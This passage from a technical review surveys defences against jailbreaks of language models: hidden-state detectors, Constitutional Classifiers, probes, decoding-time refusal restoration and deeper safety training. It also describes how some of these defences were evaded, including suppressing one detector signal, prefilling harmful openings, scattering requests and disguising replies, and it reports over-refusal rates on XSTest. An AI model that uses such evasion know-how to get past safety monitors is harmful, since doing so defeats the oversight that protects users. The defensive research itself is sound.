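| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |

Average entropy was less consistent, scoring 0.669, 0.889 and 0.617 on the same three models in the one pairing where the researchers compare it directly.

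These scores probably don't measure jailbreaking. The harmful prompts were requests from the AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, and the researchers didn't check whether any of them got a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without chat training, so the signal can't depend on a learned refusal.

A harder and more informative test used JailbreakBench's harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of medical waste. Average AUCs for monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen3 and 0.436 on Gemma, which means the detector tended to rank the harmless requests as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful, and they describe their method as a diagnostic "rather than a finished detector".

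The paper's appendix supports a still simpler explanation, that the scores may reflect differences in length or vocabulary between the datasets. On Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt had an average AUC of 0.930 at the first of the eight layers, where the model has done almost no processing. The paper leaves comparing its scores with prompt length or topic to future work.

### JBShield and the attack that defeated it

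JBShield uses hidden states more directly. Zhang and colleagues look for two things at the last token of the prompt, a "toxic concept" that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and a "jailbreak concept" that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. They estimate each as a direction v, using 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks of a given type. A new prompt with hidden state h gets two scores, each at its own layer:

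toxic score = cos(h − harmless average, v_toxic)

jailbreak score = cos(h − harmful average, v_jailbreak)

JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should exceed only the first threshold, and the model can refuse it on its own. Harmless role-play should exceed only the second.

The average detection rate was 95% across the nine jailbreak types and five models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and 13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). A second component changes the hidden states of flagged prompts to restore the model's refusal, and the researchers report that it cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

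The paper gives no false-alarm rates, but its F1 scores allow an estimate. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. For human-written jailbreaks on Mistral-7B, the detection rate was 84% and F1 was 0.86, with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. That implies false alarms on about 11% of the harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct.

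Requiring both signals also failed on some models. Zhang and colleagues took 850 AutoDAN role-play prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield correctly passed 91% to 97% of them on Vicuna-7B and the two Llama models, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. On those two models, the template itself evidently activated the toxic concept. A high harm score on a prompt that uses a template may therefore not show that the model has detected harm in the request.

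The researchers also tested attackers who knew about JBShield, using three kinds of attack adapted to it. On Llama-3-8B, all three failed every time. The highest success rate on any model was 18%, for an adapted AutoDAN attack on Vicuna-7B. (The text of the paper gives that attack's average over the five models as 0.4%, but the individual results average 3.6%.)

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the exercise on Llama-3-8B with a stronger attack. In the attack's best of five settings, 53.4% of its prompts both escaped detection and got an unsafe reply. The attack produced a usable prompt for only 88 of the 100 requests, so it succeeded on 47 of the 100. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind didn't help, as success rates ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. With JBShield's second component also running, the attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time in the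 best original setting.

The jailbreak concept was present in all of these prompts, but the toxic concept was almost never above its threshold. A rule that requires both signals fails when an attacker suppresses either one. Flagging prompts with either signal would fix this, but it would also flag harmless role-play, which the second signal was meant to prevent.

### Comparing refusal profiles over several layers

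Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones. For each of the prompt's last five tokens, it measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, giving a profile of 15 numbers.

RTV compares this profile f with the profiles of 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

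d(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here μ is the average profile of one group and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose one number averages 0.10 for harmless prompts. A prompt with 0.20 is unremarkable if harmless prompts usually vary by 0.10, but very unusual if they vary by 0.02. The distance also accounts for combinations. If the values at two layers normally rise and fall together, a prompt with a high value at one and a low value at the other is unusual even if both values are common.

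RTV scores a prompt by its distance to the harmless or harmful group, whichever is nearer, and flags it if that distance is too large. Calibration therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests pass because their profile is familiar, and the model should refuse them anyway. The prompts that had evaded JBShield stood out because they lay between the two groups at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. Harmless and plain harmful prompts stayed consistent across the layers.

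RTV had an AUC of 0.99 on the 164 prompts from that attack. It caught all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 81% at a 1% rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 2% of alerts would be real at the 5% rate and 7.5% at the 1% rate. The 1% rate is imprecise because it amounts to two false alarms among 200 ordinary test prompts.

The researchers then tried the nine jailbreak types from the JBShield paper, with 50 prompts of each. With a 5% false alarm rate, RTV caught every prompt of five types and 96% of the human-written jailbreaks. It did worse on GCG (88%), AutoDAN (72%) and PAIR (58%), where JBShield had caught 98%, 97% and 77%. However, JBShield's figures depend on having 30 examples of the same attack type, and a real defender wouldn't know which type was coming. Derya and Sunar attribute the PAIR result to the attack's natural wording, which leaves hidden states close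 to those of harmless prompts. PAIR can also succeed with the refusal signal intact, and RTV would treat such a prompt as an ordinary harmful request.

Attackers who knew every detail of RTV succeeded on 7% of requests, and their attacks took 13 times as many steps as the one that beat JBShield. They could usually stop the model from refusing, but not while keeping all 15 numbers within the normal range, because removing refusal at layer 18 moves the profile away from that of harmless prompts.

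That is encouraging, but the 7% comes from the defence's own designers, and JBShield's 0% on the same model also came from its designers. Derya and Sunar tested only attacks that add tokens to a prompt, on one 8-billion-parameter model. They cite Bailey and colleagues, who found that attackers who could directly alter a model's input vectors got past Mahalanobis detectors that used raw hidden states. Nobody has reported whether RTV withstands the same attack.

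### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers of commercial models can also monitor the reply. The simplest method is to ask the same model whether its reply is harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this caught 32% to 56% of jailbreaks on Mistral-7B but almost none on the two Vicuna models, apparently because those models couldn't follow the instructions for the check. A separate classifier is more dependable, and if it runs while the model is writing, the system can stop a reply before the user sees much of it.

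Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that the original system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use.

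Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text so that the prompt looked innocent. They could also have the model reply in riddles or substitute names, which a classifier given only the reply could not interpret. These disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two attacks with scattered requests and disguised replies cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

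Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. They made up for that with a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

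In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's hidden states. At each token, it multiplies the states from all layers by learned weights and sums the results. The researchers estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training the probe raises a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole conversations but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry lesson and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared lesson towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight each position's training loss by

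w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged logit for harm and τ is 1. A position with a logit of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a logit of −2. Training then concentrates on the passages that look most harmful, and the probe can give the lesson a low score without a penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

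The probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats. It almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

The table compares the four systems in the paper. Cost is relative to the researchers' own version of the earlier two-classifier design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

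| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security from the last step is much less certain. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, the chance would have been about 12%. The systems also protected different Claude models. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the final system that got answers to all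 eight questions. Paid testers found no such attack on the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside that programme later did with the help of automated tools.

The final system's refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 50 exchanges in every 100,000. If jailbreaks on these subjects made up one in 1,000 exchanges, the system would be missing at least half of them, so they are presumably much rarer. If they made up one in 100,000, at most about 2% of the flagged exchanges could be jailbreaks.

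### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

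Unlike Anthropic's, their cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and runs the language model only on prompts that score in between. Running it on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

Long prompts were the main obstacle. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 score 4 for harm and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.98, so a probe that averages over tokens would classify the prompt as harmless. A probe that uses the highest token score would catch it, but would also be more likely to flag long harmless prompts, because they have more chances of containing a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts from two designs, one using the maximum from each of several scoring units and the other using the highest average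 over any ten neighbouring tokens. Training on long prompts gave similar results but took over ten times the resources.

These designs did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the probe. This agrees with the tests of FJD and JBShield, and is a reason to use a probe as a low-compute first filter rather than the only defence.

Anthropic's published results also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's cover only cyberattacks. This narrow focus makes it easier to keep false alarms low, but these detectors offer no protection when someone uses the same template to ask for help with fraud.

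## Restoring refusal while the reply is being generated

Some defences intervene while the model is writing, so that a model under attack goes back to refusing, whereas a detector can only block a conversation or let it through. An operator can add these defences to a model already in service because they leave its weights unchanged, although two of them also need a fine-tuned copy of the model.

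### Correcting the opening tokens

Because the rest of a reply depends so heavily on how it opens, early defences of this kind corrected only the opening. The method in *SafeDecoding* (2024) runs the model next to an "expert", a copy fine-tuned on the model's own refusals. For the first two tokens of the reply, it mixes their next-token distributions:

p(v) = p_model(v) + λ·[p_expert(v) − p_model(v)]

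The expert has no influence at λ = 0 and sole influence at λ = 1. (The formula is rearranged from the one Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use in *SafeThinker*, which extends the method.) SafeDecoding also limits the choice to tokens that rank high in both distributions. It goes down both rankings until they share a set number of tokens, which is two in this invented example.

| First token | Model, with template | Expert | Mixed, λ = 0.5 | Shared tokens only |
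|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Here | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 |

The model's top three tokens are "Sure", "I" and "Here", and the expert's are "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", so only "I" and "Sure" remain. Greedy decoding now picks "I" instead of "Sure". But the limit has also removed "Sorry", the expert's second-ranked token, because the template pushed it to the bottom of the model's ranking. Fang and colleagues point out that when the two models' rankings differ greatly, SafeDecoding has to consider many more tokens and may still dilute or lose the ones that begin a refusal.

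On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of GCG from 100% to 4% and that of DeepInception from 100% to zero. In later tests, reported in *One Trigger Token Is Enough* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 98% of Vicuna-7B's replies to another attack, ReNeLLM, contained no refusal phrase even with SafeDecoding running. SafeDecoding also lowered GPT-4's ratings of ordinary answers by 9% on Vicuna-7B and 13% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it often ended the reply before the model had written anything.

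Gu and colleagues turned 50 harmful requests into GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and applied four existing defences, including SafeDecoding. Of the resulting refusals, 98% to 100% began with "I", as the model's ordinary refusals do. The researchers concluded that these defences work by getting the model to produce its usual refusal opening, which they call safety trigger tokens.

Their own method, D-STT, inserts that opening directly. It collects 72 refusals from the model and counts how they begin:

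P_safety(v) = (number of refusals that begin with v) / 72

Every reply then starts with a token drawn from this distribution, whether or not the request is harmful, and the model writes the rest as usual. Harmless requests can still get helpful answers, because a helpful answer can also begin with "I". For example, when the protected Llama-2 was asked how to wrap a present, its reply opened with a line about being glad to be asked and then gave instructions. Forcing more tokens constrains the reply much more. On Llama-2, one forced token lowered answer quality by about 1.5%, two by 11% and four by 23.5%.

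The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness scores, from 1 (harmless) to 5, averaged over the eight attacks in the study. It also gives refusal rates for the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, D-STT | XSTest refusals, no defence | XSTest refusals, D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.92 | 1.24 | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.40 | 1.03 | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 1.60 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
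| Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 1.71 | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.02 | 1.69 | 9.2% | 11.6% |

These scores are more informative than the paper's attack success rates, which depend on a search for refusal phrases. On undefended Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN attacks had an average harm score of 4.34, but the search counted only 18% of them as successful.

Disrupting the opening that an attack aims for can lower its success rate, but the choice of token also matters. On Vicuna-7B, starting every reply with "Hi" cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 46%, while a trigger token cut it to 6%. Gu and colleagues also tried to defeat D-STT with an instruction that banned the words that usually follow "I" in a refusal. This attack failed every time on both models tested, but a single fixed instruction is a weaker test than an attacker who keeps adapting.

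A forced opening cannot help when the attacker has already written the opening as a prefill. Fang and colleagues report that attacks with 20 prefilled tokens succeeded against Llama-3-8B more than 80% of the time despite SafeDecoding. A forced opening also doesn't help with persona templates that allow a refusal and then ask for a second answer, or with replies that turn harmful after a genuine refusal. Gu and colleagues accept that D-STT relies entirely on shallow alignment, but argue that attacks on later parts of a reply are harder to construct. That is true of optimised suffixes, but attackers can write a prefill without any optimisation.

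### Routing requests by estimated risk

SafeThinker extends the use of an expert to the whole reply. A small classifier, called the gateway, uses the model's final hidden layer to estimate the probabilities that a request is harmful or safe. If the two differ by more than a margin δ, SafeThinker accepts the gateway's classification. Otherwise it treats the request as uncertain. With δ at 0.4, for example, it accepts the classification if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but treats the request as uncertain if they are 0.6 and 0.4.

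Requests that the gateway classifies as harmful get a fixed refusal, and those it classifies as safe go to the expert, which writes the whole reply. The expert handles these requests because the gateway often misclassifies prefill attacks as safe. Fang and colleagues therefore trained the expert on examples in which a reply begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal.

For uncertain requests, the model and the expert generate the reply together. At each token, the system computes the cosine similarity of their probabilities over the shared tokens. If the similarity is high, it mixes the distributions as SafeDecoding does. If it is low, the system takes the token from the expert alone, which avoids the problem of strong disagreement between the two models. In the worked example, the similarity over "I" and "Sure" is 0.59, so with any threshold above that, the system would use the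 expert's token, "I".

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, as judged by a DeepSeek model.

| Defence | 20-token prefill | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 23.0% |
| Expert for every request | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Joint generation for every request | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Full system | 5.5% | 0.0% |

The expert resisted prefills better alone than as part of the full system, so most of that protection comes from the expert's training. Joint generation helped more against DeepInception's nested stories. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full system stopped nearly every attack except those that disguise the request by encoding it, which succeeded 9.4% of the time.

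Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.56 to 6.39, compared with 5.80 under SafeDecoding, and replies took about as long as usual. But Fang and colleagues measured usefulness on conversation, mathematics and database queries, which are poor tests of how the method handles harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The operator also has to keep a second model in memory. The fine-tuned copy answers even safe requests, so the claim that the model's weights are unchanged is only narrowly true.

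### Checking for harm at any depth

Several studies found that refusal forms at the post-instruction tokens, which normally appear just before a reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, call these tokens the assistant header and insert them again in the middle of the reply, as if the model were about to start a new turn.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary branch of the conversation and adds the header to it. In the version called *rethinking*, the model then writes up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system sends it to the user and stops. If not, it discards the branch and the original reply continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the hidden state at the header, without generating more tokens in the branch, and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

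The header in the branch comes after both the request and the harmful text, so the model can draw on both. Disguising the request with a template is therefore less useful once the reply openly contains harmful material. On Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states at a header placed at the start of the reply overlapped for harmful and harmless conversations. They separated more clearly when the header was inserted later in the reply, while hidden states at the latest ordinary token became harder to tell apart. Probes at the header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations across several model families.

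Rethinking is better evidence than the probe that the model classifies the text as harmful, because the model writes the refusal itself. Rethinking was less reliable on a distilled DeepSeek model, where the probe still worked almost perfectly. That model's hidden states evidently distinguish harmful text from harmless text, even though the model often fails to refuse the harmful text.

To test the method at different depths, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers and used the openings of those answers as prefills. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% on undefended open models. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer prefills, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Rethinking raised its refusal rate back above 95%, even with 500 tokens. The probe stayed near 100% on the open models at every depth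 up to 2,500 tokens.

The table covers Gemma-2-9B after 500 prefilled tokens, with the range over four benchmarks, and false refusals on XSTest.

| Defence | Harmful replies refused or stopped | XSTest false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model to judge its own reply | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (separate 12B model) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
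| Header with rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100.0% | 0.4% |

The XSTest figures in the last four rows count only the check's alarms. Gemma refuses 14% of XSTest requests on its own, so users of the version with the probe would still get refusals at least that often.

With a check every 25 tokens, the probe cut Gemma-2-9B's average attack success rate from over 50% to 2% against four common attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP). After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still stopped more than 99% of replies with a 100-token prefill, whereas 50 steps were enough to cut the refusal rate of the model trained on recovery examples from 90% to 10%. Replies in code or disguised language defeat many detectors, but none of the four attacks is built around producing them. The attacks were also not designed to get past this probe.

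A check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory on an 8-billion-parameter model, because the system reuses computation stored from earlier tokens. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one more token, so checking every 100 tokens adds about 1% to the total and checking every 25 tokens adds about 4%. A separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token reply.

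Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check on a harmless reply had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 2,500-token reply with 25 checks would have about a 2.5% chance of being cut off. Checking less often would reduce this risk, but the user might see more harmful text before the system stopped the reply.

### Changing the hidden states

A defence can also alter the model's computation at every token instead of stopping the reply. This can make the model refuse harmless requests. The edits that reversed the effect of a role-play scenario, for example, made Gemma-2-9B refuse most of them. *TERM* proposes adjusting the strength of the change for each prompt, without choosing a refusal direction in advance.

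The method measures attention entropy, or how widely the attention heads in one layer spread their attention over earlier tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since this varies between prompts, TERM compares recent tokens with the end of the prompt:

deviation = H_recent − H_prompt − δ

Here δ allows for small harmless increases. TERM scales the deviation by its typical size so far, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and averages it over time to give a control signal C. A brief rise in entropy therefore has little effect, but a lasting one builds up. The signal determines how much of the layer's contribution to keep:

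new output = input + ω·(output − input), with ω = max(−1, 1 − β·C)

Suppose β is 2 and the layer would normally change one number in the hidden state from 10 to 14. If C is 0.25, ω is 0.5 and the layer raises the number only to 12. If C is 0.75, ω is −0.5 and the layer lowers the number to 8.

The table gives the average share of attacks stopped over seven types, and the average refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests.

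| Model | Attacks stopped, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |

The results are very good on the first three models, which are the paper's main test cases. The gains on the other models are much smaller, and two of them refused more harmless requests than before. With TERM, Llama-3.1-8B ran at 94.3% of its normal speed.

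It isn't clear why the method works. When the researchers kept ω from going below zero, the share of attacks stopped on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 41.7%, barely above the rate with no defence, so nearly all the benefit depends on reversing the layer rather than just weakening it. After the intervention, hidden states for GCG prompts moved towards the refusal direction and those for XSTest prompts moved away, which fits the results but doesn't explain them. The method also needs the comparison with the prompt, since the model refused 77.8% of harmless requests without it. Relying on the prompt could be a weakness, because the attacker writes it and might be able to raise its entropy. The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

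In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) make a cruder change by skipping whole layers. They trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, using a compressed version of the hidden states. For each new prompt, the system skips any layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7.

With this defence, 22 of 100 jailbreak prompts still produced harmful output, and 6 of 100 harmless prompts produced disrupted replies. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful output could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. Skipping only the attention part of the selected layers was worse, with 39 harmful outputs and 8 disrupted replies.

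The test model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B with refusal already removed, so its own safety training cannot explain the result, but the experiment could hardly restore refusal either. Truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies counted as blocked jailbreaks, so the 78 blocked attempts show that skipping layers interferes with jailbreaks, not that the model refused them. Kadali and Papalexakis also do not report how often the same prompts succeeded without skipping layers. Most of the 22 failures were persona templates that repeated their instructions throughout the prompt, and the study included no machine-optimised attacks.

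### Withdrawing prefill

A provider can stop callers from writing the start of the model's reply. Anthropic states in its API reference that some of its models return an error when a request ends with a partial reply for the model to continue (a prefill). The software company Agno, in its changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), lists Claude 4.6 and later models as lacking prefill. In the Databricks forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported the same error with Claude Opus 4.7.

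The change blocks one of the most reliable attacks on models without such a restriction, adds no delay and causes no over-refusal. It doesn't affect templates that only ask the model to begin in a certain way. Callers can also still include earlier replies in the conversation history, even ones the model never wrote. But a user message has to follow them, so the post-instruction tokens come between the invented text and the model's next words. This gives the model a chance to refuse, much as header reinsertion does.

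Without prefill, developers lose a useful tool. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, recommended it for fixing the format of a reply, skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent, though it was already unavailable when Claude used extended thinking. Structured-output settings and system instructions can replace some of these uses. Existing software needed changes too. Agno reports that conversations ending with the model's turn caused silent failures and malformed requests, which it fixed by automatically adding a user message. Outside testers can also no longer use prefill to measure how a hosted model continues a harmful opening.

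### Comparing the methods

The studies used different attacks, models and judges, so the figures in this table indicate what each method costs but don't rank them.

| Method | Access needed | Added delay | Effect on harmless requests | Part of the reply protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities and a fine-tuned copy | 6–15% per token | Answer quality fell 9–13% | First two tokens |
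| D-STT | Control of the first token | 2–6% per token | 1 to 9 points more refusals on XSTest | First token |
| SafeThinker | Hidden states and a fine-tuned copy | Very little | Small loss of quality, over-refusal uncertain | Whole reply |
| Header with rethinking | Ability to insert the header | Up to 20 tokens per check | Alarms on 6.2% of XSTest | From each check onwards |
| Header with probe | Hidden states | About one token per check | Alarms on 0.4% of XSTest | From each check onwards |
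| TERM | Attention and hidden states | About 6% per token | Fewer refusals on some models, more on others | Whole reply |
| Layer bypass | Hidden states and control of layers | Described as minimal | 6 of 100 replies disrupted | Whole reply |
| No prefill | Control of the interface | None | None, but developers lose a feature | Opening only |

A provider that runs its own model could sensibly withdraw prefill and add a probe at the header. Withdrawing prefill removes the easiest way to force a harmful opening, and the probe can catch replies that turn harmful later for other reasons. D-STT is easier to install, but it gives little protection on Llama-3.1-8B and none against replies that turn harmful after the first sentence. TERM would be attractive if its results on the three main models held up elsewhere, but so far they mostly haven't.

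All of these defences depend on the operator controlling the software that runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so protection for those models has to be built into the weights.

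## Training refusal that does not depend on the opening tokens

Ordinary safety training builds refusal into the weights but changes little about the model's responses beyond the opening tokens. Researchers have tried several ways to train refusal that lasts longer, each addressing a different weakness. Refusal may end after a few tokens, depend on the chat template, or depend on a single direction in the model's activations, or the model may detect harm without acting on it.

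### Replies that begin badly and recover

Ordinary safety data contains no reply that starts to answer a harmful request and then stops. To supply such replies, Qi and colleagues made 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

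To preserve ordinary answers, the researchers added harmless instructions x′ paired with the model's own original answers y′. The model minimises

loss = 0.2 · E[−ln p(r | x, h₁…h_k)] + 0.8 · E[−ln p(y′ | x′)]

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had its normal safety training. The table gives attack success rates before and after.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
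| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill result is the least surprising, because a prefill looks just like the training examples. The drop for GCG is better evidence for the shallow-alignment account. The training examples contained no suffixes, yet suffixes lost half or more of their effect. This is what we would expect if suffixes work by making the model produce an agreeable opening, which it then continues. Almost one attack in five still succeeded, though.

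The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, AlpacaEval is a poor test of over-refusal because few of its instructions sound dangerous.

Training on recovery examples also becomes less effective deep into a reply. In the header-reinsertion experiments, Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused only about half the time after 500 prefilled tokens. Harmful fine-tuning can still undo the training, although Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning did less damage to models with this training than to models without it.

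For providers that let customers fine-tune a model, the same paper proposes a different remedy, which leaves refusal dependent on the opening tokens and protects those tokens. It multiplies each token's gradient by a weight:

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(−β_t Δ_t)), with Δ_t = ln p_original(y_t) − ln p_tuned(y_t)

Each token's weight in fine-tuning starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. A larger β makes the weight shrink faster. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so a token that has become 7.4 times as likely gets a weight of only 0.04. After the fifth token, β is 0.1, and the same change leaves the weight at 0.90. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this weighting, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual loss. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems worked slightly less well, reaching 37.4%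 accuracy instead of 41.7%. The weighting helps only when the provider controls the fine-tuning, because anyone who has the model's parameters can use the usual loss.

### Training on the worst continuation

Qi and colleagues always put the harmful text at the start of the reply, so Lyu and colleagues tested putting it later. They took a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and let the model continue from there. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and ten harmful tokens could be enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Extending refusal over more opening tokens doesn't fix this, because the model tends to continue the most recent text.

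Their training method solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem searches for the partial reply s from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully. The outer problem trains the model to refuse from that point:

minimise over θ: E[−ln p_θ(r | x, s*)], where s* = argmax_{s ∈ A} Φ_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and A is a set of candidates. For each training request, the researchers cut the refusal at 32 random positions and added 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. The score Φ compares how readily the model would continue the harm with how readily it would start refusing again:

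Φ(s) = (1/T) ln p(next T harmful tokens | s) − max_c (1/|c|) ln p(c | s)

The second term uses the most likely of four short refusal phrases c. If the average log-probability per token at one position is −0.7 for the harmful continuation and −3.0 for that refusal phrase, Φ is 2.3. If these averages are −1.2 and −0.9 at another position, Φ there is −0.3, and the model trains on the first position. Once the model has learned to recover there, a different position may become the worst one.

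A second, equally weighted loss on harmless instructions protects ordinary answers. The table shows attack success rates with 25 and 100 harmful tokens for this method and for training on recovery examples that use a fixed 50-token harmful opening.

| Model | Training | Insertion, 25 → 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 → 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery examples | 18.4% → 34.3% | 3.8% → 20.9% |
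| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst case | 2.7% → 5.9% | 6.5% → 21.2% |
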